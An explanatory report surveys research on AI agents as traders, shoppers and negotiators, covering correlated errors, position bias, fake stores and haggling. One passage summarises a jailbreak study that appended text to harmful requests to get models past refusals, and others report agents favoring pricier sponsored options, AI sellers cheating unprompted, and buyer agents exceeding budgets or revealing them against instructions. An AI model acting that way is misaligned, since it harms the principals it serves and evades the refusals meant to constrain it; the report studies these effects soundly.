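In one kind of market, AI traders have behaved much more sensibly than people. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran a type of experiment at Caltech that economists have long used to produce price bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 rounds, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash.

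The researchers filled each AI market with 20 copies of one model and told each copy to maximize its own profit. The copies could write notes for themselves to read in later rounds. The researchers also ran 19 markets with people, who traded under the same rules and received matching instructions but also did a short risk task between rounds. The typical gap between the price and the share's value of 14, measured as root mean square error, was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. For the average price in the human markets, it was about 21.

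These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But accurate pricing and coherence are different things. A person who pays 20 for a share in the hope of selling it at 25 may be consistent, and an agent could price the share perfectly and still have circular preferences about hotels. The experiment gave every trader the numbers needed to work out the right price, so it is more like the protein problem than like most shopping. It does suggest that an agent is harder to overcharge when it can calculate what something is worth.

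Even in this market, some AI traders mispriced the shares. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro let the price fall well below 14, although anyone could have profited by buying shares and holding them to the end. When Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of the six models into the same market, the price stayed near 14 in two of three runs. In the other run, a bubble formed but peaked at a lower price than the average human bubble.

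## Whether copies share the same exploitable flaws

A seller who finds a trick that works on one copy of a shopping agent may be able to use it on every other copy. How likely this is depends partly on the kind of flaw. If two copies share an error, such as thinking a $50 kettle is worth $80, a seller can overcharge them both, even if each copy's preferences are perfectly coherent. Copies can also share an incoherence. If both prefer kettle A to B, B to C, and C to A, a seller can lead them through the same cycle of swaps. Most research on how alike AI agents are has measured shared errors or similar choices, and only a little of it bears on shared incoherence.

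### What ten copies are worth

Agents have correlated errors when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if the agents always fail together. The average of N independent forecasts has a variance of σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single forecast's error. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²·(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The effective number of independent agents is the number of independent forecasters whose average would vary by the same amount:

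effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, took this formula from survey sampling. They gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, $100 each to bet on 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and using 40 copies didn't help. In separate tests, the correlation between different models averaged about 0.40, so ten agents with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

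The last column of the next table assumes that every agent gets 30% of questions wrong, about the same as the single copy. The chance that a second agent gets a question wrong, given that the first did, is then 0.3 + 0.7ρ.

| Correlation | Worth of ten agents | Worth of unlimited agents | Chance that a second agent fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Unlimited | 30% |
| 0.4 (different models) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 58% |
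| 0.7 (copies of one model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Correlation between agents' mistakes helps a seller who can choose which mistake to exploit, even though it doesn't change how many mistakes each agent makes. Suppose a seller knows 100 tricks, and each agent falls for 30 of them. If the agents' mistakes are independent, each trick works on about 30% of agents. If the mistakes coincide perfectly, 30 of the tricks work on every agent, and the seller needs only one of those.

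Copies of a model seem to become more alike late in training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after a step that trains it to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. The correlation in errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80. But the models were old and mostly small, and the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which the models may all have picked up from similar text. The study also measured only shared errors, not whether copies can be exploited in the same way.

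### Weaknesses that different models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all missed the same 6 questions in a small sample of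 46 science questions.

These studies also measured shared error, but text that manipulates a model is closer to what a dishonest seller might use. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) tested how widely models share a weakness to such text. They added text to harmful requests to get models to answer instead of refusing, and counted how many different attacks it took to succeed against every model in a group. Eight models with nothing in common might take eight attacks, while eight copies that always respond the same way would take only one.

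The researchers next trained the models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, and then on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed at each stage.

| | Group of eight models | Group of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| After further training on Claude's answers | 3.8 | 1.7 |

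Developers often train models on another model's output because it is a cheap way to pass on skills. These results suggest that it can also make the models' weaknesses more alike. Testing each model separately could miss much of this effect. In a third group, made up of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers cut the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group by 15%, while the models' individual resistance fell by only about 5%.

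The attacks relied on full access to the models' internal workings, which a seller would have only for models that anyone can download. They also did not involve circular preferences, so the study measured shared vulnerability to other kinds of exploitation.

### Choosing alike when it pays to differ

Copies also make similar choices when no answer is wrong. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some players only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player, and some for giving a different answer. The AI players received instructions describing the reward, but no money. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

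| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models interpreted the task correctly and adjusted their answers in the right direction, but they were much worse than people at giving different answers from each other. When different answers were rewarded, copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. Telling the models they were playing against a copy of themselves made little difference on average.

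The researchers got better results by having each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Two copies then matched only 12% of the time on average. Operators could make agents less alike by changing the software around the model, at least in tasks where any valid answer will do. A shopping agent has less freedom, since it can't choose a kettle at random if one is clearly the best buy.

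The experiment measured how similar the choices were, not whether they were mistaken or incoherent. Similarity still matters for exploitation because a seller who has tested one copy can better predict what the next will choose. The seller would learn much less about the next human customer from the same amount of testing.

### Traders who believe the same false report

Agents that behave alike can be useful in a market if they are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market rose.

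The researchers then gave every trader the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

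In a separate experiment, Ross and colleagues tested whether more capable models behave more alike. Seven models made trades in 64 scenarios, and the researchers removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining behavior was more strongly correlated between more capable models, but coming from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging across models could reduce the variance of this remaining behavior from 0.021 to about 0.010 at best. By the effective-number formula, averaging any number of such models would reduce variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

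The evidence that better models make markets less stable is partly indirect, because one experiment links capability to correlation and another shows that similar traders do damage when they believe the same false report. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in the misinformation test, traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The losses also came from shared error rather than incoherence, since a perfectly coherent trader who believed the false comments would have sold too.

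### A crowd that the market broke up

The rules of a market can limit how long agents keep making the same choice. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 AI agents booking trucks from 20 carriers over 30 days, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, as many as 38 of the 50 agents chose the same carrier. Given the same set of carriers, all three companies' models favored the same one. In one set, that was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, so choosing it wasn't obviously a mistake.

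The favorite soon ran out of trucks and raised its prices, so the agents had to choose other carriers. At first, the top three carriers received 79% of first choices. By the end, their share was 42% on a running measure that gave recent days more weight, compared with 18% when agents chose at random. Limited capacity made the agents spread out, and prices affected how quickly they did. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favorite lost customers more slowly but ended up with a similar share.

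This meant the shippers paid nearly twice as much per unit by the end of the month. Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left worked better, reducing the final concentration by about a third and doubling the shippers' gains. Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect.

The study measured how similar choices were in a market where each carrier had a limited number of trucks. A seller who charges agents for switching between digital subscriptions may have no such limit. That seller could sell the same losing series of swaps to thousands of copies, and no shortage would force any of them to choose differently.

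### What makes copies behave differently

Copies of a model can behave differently because of random sampling. Begin and colleagues varied temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation between copies' errors from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Raising it to 1.5 cut the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell from about 71% to 62%.

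Instructions can have a similar effect. When Begin and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to act for people of different ages, occupations and backgrounds, the models' choices became more like those of the human players, though the models still did worse when the game rewarded choosing differently from others. In one run of the freight market, agents told to put cost first paid an average price of 0.50 in the final week, while those told to put reliability first paid 1.48.

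Real shopping agents would differ in more ways than these. Two copies might have different purchase histories, budgets and tools, and one might check every price with a program while the other relied on the model's judgment. Ezaki and colleagues describe the uniformity they found on the first day as an upper bound because all 50 agents used the same instructions apart from their stated priorities.

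But these differences protect principals only if they affect the flaw. An agent that favors whichever kettle it sees first may do so whether its principal wants a cheap kettle or a durable one. Even if the differences halve the share of agents that fall for a trick, a seller may still find it worth searching for, because recovering the cost of the search only takes twice as long. In the earlier example of a $5,000 search, it would take ten days instead of five.

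### The dispute over relying on one algorithm

Many researchers worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a crop if every field has the same variety. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the harm is smaller than critics suppose. They write mainly about hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out whether employers use one algorithm or many.

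This argument doesn't carry over well to exploitation, because no fixed number of agents has to lose money. If one trick works on every copy, all their principals can lose at once. Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of people who "game" algorithms is more relevant. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target, but having many algorithms doesn't remove the temptation to game them, because someone can pick one and learn to fool it. They add that a single algorithm's faults may be easier to detect.

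Diversity among models mainly raises a seller's cost of finding flaws. Suppose ten equally popular models each have a different flaw that costs $5,000 to find. Reaching all their users would cost $50,000, compared with $5,000 if everyone used one model. If some of the models share a flaw, diversity adds less to the seller's cost. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues needed about five attacks for eight models, and fewer than four after the models had trained on the same sources. The ratio may differ for shopping tricks, but counting brands can overstate a market's diversity when models share flaws.

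Hedden and Raghavan's preferred remedy is to combine several algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In their hiring simulations, the combined algorithm chose better candidates than employers did when each used its own. But the simulations assumed that the algorithms made independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. The Colombian law test shows what can happen when models share mistakes and a majority vote counts every model equally.

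They do think one objection to monoculture has force. Separate algorithms may explore more options, while a single one may give up on a good option after early bad luck. If all shopping agents shared one record of past purchases, a few late deliveries could put every agent off a usually reliable seller. This shared error could cost principals money even if nobody was trying to exploit them.

### Evidence on shared incoherence

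The best evidence that copies share incoherence comes from asking one model the same question repeatedly, because each new conversation is in effect a new copy with the same instructions. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B usually repeated its forecasts exactly, so copies given the same questions should mostly show the same contradictions. But the copies of a deployed agent receive different text, and the same tests showed that different text can change how coherent a model is.

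Preferences may vary more between copies. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare pairs of items many times, including which of two jokes was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the forecasting model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. For almost every model and task, the researchers could rule out a single ranking with random noise as an explanation for the answers. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted them better.

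How consistent each copy's preferences are within a conversation affects whether a seller can use the same money pump on every copy. Suppose a model follows the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Across all its answers, it favors A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. If each copy sticks to one ranking for a whole conversation, none will pay for a full cycle of trades that ends where it started, even though the model as a whole seems to have circular preferences. If a copy switches rankings between offers, a patient seller can keep collecting fees, as with any agent whose preferences vary at random. Chawla and colleagues' comparisons don't show whether copies switch rankings during a long shopping task.

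The number of rankings also depended on the subject. Google's Gemma 4 31B had effectively one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five for the dilemmas. Copies might therefore agree closely about hotels but much less about restaurants. Chawla and colleagues also found that two models could share an underlying ranking even when their overall rankings disagreed, so a series of offers that worked on one model might sometimes work on another.

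In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the ones they chose, and found that the models shared many preferences. The models ranked types of questions in similar orders, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less about types of paid work, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, but the study did not measure whether different models had the same ones.

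More accurate models agreed more in their errors, while more capable models had fewer preference cycles for a seller to exploit. If both patterns hold for shopping agents, tricks that work on many of them will increasingly exploit shared mistakes, and making the agents' preferences more consistent won't stop those tricks.

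## Whether sellers can find and use flaws in shopping agents

Researchers have changed what AI shopping agents buy by moving products around a page, rewording descriptions and replying faster than rival sellers. None of these experiments led an agent through a cycle of swaps, so they show that sellers can steer agents, but not that anyone has money-pumped one. The most recent evidence of agents making bad purchases mainly involves fake deals and fake stores. A loss counts as exploitation through incoherence only if a coherent buyer with the same information would have avoided it.

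### The same products in a different order

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They took the listings from Amazon, in eight categories from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent sees a picture of the page and buys one product. The researchers tell it only that the customer wants a good product of that type and has no particular requirements.

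The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products, changing their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and labelling some "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining". All these changes were random, so if products sell better in the top row, it can't be because better products tend to be there. The main tests used three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran without extended reasoning, though they were instructed to explain their choices first.

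Allouah and colleagues then estimated how much each feature contributed to a choice. In their statistical model, every product has a score U, which adds up points for its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The chance that the agent buys product j is

exp(Uⱼ) ÷ Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

The next table shows what their estimates imply for eight products that differ only in position. An agent that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

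| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top row | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom row | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, top row | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, bottom row | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top row | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom row | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favored the top row but favored different columns, so a shop would need to know which model an agent used to take full advantage of the effect. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third.

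The estimates suggest that a good position could be worth a lot of money. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 points, while each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price subtracts 1.623 points. The two effects cancel out when the price is multiplied by exp(1.224 ÷ 1.623), or about 2.1. A lamp that costs $20 in the bottom row could therefore cost about $42.50 in the top row and sell just as well. The equivalent price is about $38 with GPT-4.1 and $23.40 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

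A shop probably couldn't charge that much. The researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market, so a doubling may lie outside the range they tested. Position also seems to matter much less when the products are easy to compare. In a separate test, the eight products were identical except that one was cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper product every time, whereas the estimates above imply that a 10% discount would raise its chance of being chosen from 12.5% to only about 14%. The table below shows how often each model chose the wrong product in these tests and in a similar one where a single product had a slightly higher rating. Choosing at random would be wrong 87.5% of the time.

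| | One product 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In some failures, the model treated all the products as identical in its explanation, so it apparently missed the difference. A coherent buyer who misread a price would make the same mistake. The newer models rarely made this mistake with prices, which suggests that a seller can't easily charge them more for the same lamp. A seller may still be able to use a lamp's position to sell them a more expensive one that differs in several ways from its rivals.

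Position effects look like incoherence. If an agent picks lamp A when A is on top and lamp B when B is on top, no single ranking of the lamps fits both choices. A coherent buyer might still take a high position as a sign of quality, since shops often put popular products first. That could explain why all three models favored the top row, but it's harder to explain why GPT-4.1 favored the left and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle. Telling the agents to ignore position also made little difference. The principal's loss is limited to overpaying or getting a worse product on each purchase, much like the loss of eBay bidders who neglected shipping fees.

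The label "Overall Pick" raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, to 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A coherent buyer could reasonably treat a shop's recommendation as evidence of quality. A shop that secretly sold the label to the highest bidder would be profiting by deceiving the buyer.

Sellers can't count on these effects to last. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. A shop that had moved its most profitable products to the bottom row for the preview version would have needed to move them to the top.

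### Letting an AI rewrite the listing

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether a seller could gain sales without knowing anything about an agent's biases. For each product category and each of the three buying models, they ran 200 shopping trips with the products shuffled and recorded what sold. They picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. They gave a second AI model, acting for the seller, a picture of the page, the product's features and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trips with the new description and the same shuffles.

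A single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in 6 of 24 cases (25%), by 9 to 23.6 percentage points. Across all 24 cases, the average gain was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the researchers used the customary 5% significance level, chance alone would have produced about one significant result in 24.

The experiment suggests that finding something that works on agents can be very cheap. A seller visited by 1,000 GPT-4.1 agents a day would make about 56 more sales a day from an average rewrite. The rewrite takes one request to an AI model, which costs far less than the $5,000 search in the earlier break-even example. A real seller might not know its competitors' sales, but it could test new descriptions privately on any model it can access. Its rivals could do the same, and Allouah and colleagues point out that the effects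 might shrink or grow if many sellers rewrote their listings at once.

It's harder to say whether the extra sales came from incoherence. The rewriting model had a list of features and may have added useful information that the original description left out. A coherent buyer would respond to that too. If the rewrite only rephrased information the agent already had, a different choice would be a sign of incoherence. The experiment also measured only sales, which can change without harming customers. For example, a customer loses nothing if their agent switches from one $15 mousepad to an equally good one at the same price.

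Sellers who want to influence agents may have to experiment, because tactics designed for people don't work reliably on agents. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) report testing eight common promotional tactics on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models the way they influence people. Scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the agents less likely to choose a product.

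### The advantage of replying first

Some agents will shop by talking to sellers instead of looking at a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, in which AI assistants represent customers and other AI agents represent businesses. A customer might want a Mexican restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The assistant searches for restaurants, messages them about their menus and parking, receives proposals with prices, and pays for one. At the start, the assistant doesn't know what each restaurant charges, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget. Because the researchers invented all the customers and businesses, they could compare the purchases with the best ones available.

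*Smart Shopping* (2025), a blog post about the experiment, reports that 100 AI customers shopped among 300 simulated businesses and handled long lists of search results poorly. The best models came close to ideal results when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favored the first proposal it received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a seller as offering better quality.

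A business can benefit from this bias without knowing about it, just by replying quickly. Whether the bias is incoherent depends on when the assistant decides. If it accepts an offer before any others arrive, it has searched too little, which a coherent but impatient buyer might also do. If it has three offers to compare and picks whichever came first, its choice depends on order, as in the mock shop. An operator could find out which is happening by making the assistant wait for several offers before it chooses.

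The researchers also tested whether businesses could manipulate the assistants and reported vulnerabilities across models. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not apply to current agents. False claims and planted instructions also work on coherent buyers, so an agent can lose to manipulation without being incoherent.

### What happens when the platform and the sellers both learn

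A shop decides which products go in the top row, and sellers decide how to describe them. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated what happens when both profit from an agent's biases without ever agreeing to. The simulation, from January 2026, has one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The agent is a formula and not a working AI model. It gives each product a score:

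U = α·quality − β·price + bias

The bias term adds points for a good position, a badge such as "Best Seller", manipulative wording, or a decoy (an offer included to make another product look better). Manipulative wording adds more points in prominent positions. As in Allouah and colleagues' statistical model, a product with a higher score is more likely to sell.

The platform chooses how much its rankings depend on payments from sellers rather than on quality, and it controls the badges and decoys. Sellers choose how much to pay and how aggressively to word their descriptions. Neither the platform nor the sellers know anything about the agent's biases. Over 20,000 rounds, they try different actions and learn which ones earn the most.

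Affonso measured the customer's benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and compared it with the benefit in a market that ranks products by quality and has no manipulation. When only the platform learned, customers were 27% worse off. When only the sellers learned, customers were 9.6% better off, because sellers of better products earned more per sale and could afford more persuasion. When both learned, customers were 37% worse off, although the separate effects add up to a loss of only about 17%. The platform sold top positions, which let sellers of poor products reach the places where persuasion works best. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

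Affonso found that sellers' learning helped customers slightly when payments had a weight of 0.67 or less in the platform's ranking, but cut customers' benefit by 69% when the ranking depended only on payments (a weight of 1). Affonso describes the ranking rule as a switch, but gives no results for weights between 0.67 and 1, so the change could be more gradual.

All these results depend on numbers that Affonso assumed for the sellers' quality levels and costs, the weights the agent gives to quality and price, the strength of each bias, and the extra effect of wording in prominent positions. Some of them draw on measurements of real models, including Allouah and colleagues' experiment. Affonso takes that experiment to imply that position matters 8 to 10 times as much as variation in quality and price. This seems high, because Allouah and colleagues estimate that a place in the top row influences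 Claude Sonnet 4 only as much as an extra quarter of a star in a product's rating, and GPT-4.1 only as much as an extra eighth of a star.

The size of the position effect matters a great deal, because that effect alone made customers 29% worse off, while manipulative wording alone made them about 10% better off. Affonso also ran 82 variations of the simulation, and the harm disappeared only when the agent had no biases. A more realistic position effect would therefore probably reduce the harm without eliminating it. But the simulated agent never changes, no matter how much its customers lose, and the customers have no rival platform to use.

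If real agents behaved like this one, much of the loss would come from incoherence, because the loss depends mostly on the position of offers. But the platform in the simulation makes money by selling good positions, as in the earlier example of a marketplace that shows an agent only three offers, and nobody runs a money pump.

A company that runs both the platform and the agent can profit more directly, by having the agent favor sponsored options. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a study from Princeton and the University of Washington that tested how 23 models book flights when the customer's interests conflict with the platform's. Fifteen of them favored a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. In the mock shop, where the agent worked only for the customer, the "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances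 of being chosen. An agent that puts the platform's revenue ahead of the customer's savings may be perfectly coherent, so making it more consistent wouldn't help the customer.

### Details that cost money to check

Sellers can also benefit when an agent never looks at the information it needs. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test of this with eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models chose between coffee products and had to request each detail, such as price or package weight, separately. In some sessions, every request carried a simulated cost of $10. The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight.

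| | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |
| Goal of finding the lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often didn't ask for the package weight. They also left out the cents when dollars and cents were separate details. When the researchers combined dollars and cents into one price, the models could still leave out the weight.

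The fall from 89% to 29% may have been sensible. Suppose one bag of coffee holds 12 ounces and costs $9, another holds 16 ounces and costs $10, and checking both weights costs $20. That is far more than anyone could save on the coffee, so a coherent buyer who really had to pay it would guess. The agents that kept checking would then be wasting money, unless the principal cared only about the price per ounce.

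The test shows how a shop could take advantage of an agent. If package weights are slow or expensive to retrieve, the agent may compare only label prices and choose a small, overpriced bag. It would lose money because of missing information, not incoherence. The specific instruction largely solved the problem in the experiment, so a principal can protect herself to some extent by saying exactly what she wants.

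### Fake deals and fake stores

Shopping agents still make many mistakes when nobody is trying to cheat them. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Visa test in which agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a TV. A failed purchase may waste the principal's time or money, but a high failure rate doesn't show that an agent is incoherent or that a seller could profit from its mistakes.

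Other recent tests involve outright deception. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and Claude Opus was the only model that never did. A coherent buyer who believed in the deal would also have bought it, so the agents needed better judgment about which offers to trust. Because the models differed, a dishonest seller could make many sales to some agents and none to others.

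Scammers use AI to copy real online stores, and CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI agents often can't tell the copies from the originals. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that the data company Spokeo found 65 fake sites imitating 60 brands.

Another company, Podqi, asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The risky sites included some that impersonated real retailers or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned against it. The chatbots made no purchases in this test, but an agent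 that relied on the same answers could pay a scammer without its principal seeing the site.

People fall for these scams too. CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) cites research by the security company Malwarebytes in which 28% of consumers said they had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the past year. Some had paid professional-looking stores that never sent their orders. Malay Mail's *Too good to be true?* (2026) describes AI-generated ads that trick holiday shoppers into buying products that don't exist. A scammer can use the same fake store on both people and agents without knowing the preferences of either.

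## Whether AI counterparties exploit faster than people do

An AI seller can question a buyer's agent directly, keep track of the answers and change its offer within seconds. It's less clear how much current models use this advantage. In experiments, stronger models get better prices than weaker ones, and some AI sellers cheat without being told to. But few of the experiments compare AI exploiters with human ones, and most of the losses come from poor bargaining or missing information.

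### Haggling between models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products, including vehicles, electronics and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. The researchers told buyers to get the lowest price they could and sellers to make the most profit, and they stopped any negotiation that reached 30 rounds.

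The table shows outcomes for 39 cases in which every pair of models listed reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest negotiators, and the other three models were weaker.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with two strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
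| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

The average payment was over $1 million, so the last column mostly reflects the homes. That column also shows the sellers' revenue. Their profits would have fallen by a larger percentage because they still had to cover the wholesale cost.

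GPT-3.5 lost far more as a seller than as a buyer because it gave large discounts to almost anyone, not because strong buyers were especially good at exploiting it. The most successful buyer's average discount was only 2.6 percentage points larger than the least successful buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its average discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on which model was selling.

A bad price doesn't show that an agent is incoherent. Suppose a seller would accept anything above $300 for a laptop, and a buyer would pay up to $500. Any price in between is consistent with both sides' preferences, and a better negotiator will get more of the $200 difference.

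Some agents made more serious mistakes by breaking limits their principals had set. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in about 12% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o mini. As a seller, it accepted a price below cost in about 8% of cases, and in nearly 18.5% when the buyer had the smallest budget. A buyer could exploit this by pretending to have a small budget and then reselling the goods at the wholesale price. That would involve deceit, but a seller that followed its instructions would have refused the deal however small the buyer's budget was.

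Other agents overpaid when they had money to spare. The researchers had told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when a seller asked. Suppose a phone retails for $1,000, and the buyer's agent mentions that it can spend $1,200. The seller might then ask for $1,100, and the agent might accept, even though it knows the retail price. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never paid more than the retail price in this way. But across all the models, buyers tended to bargain less when they had larger budgets, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels.

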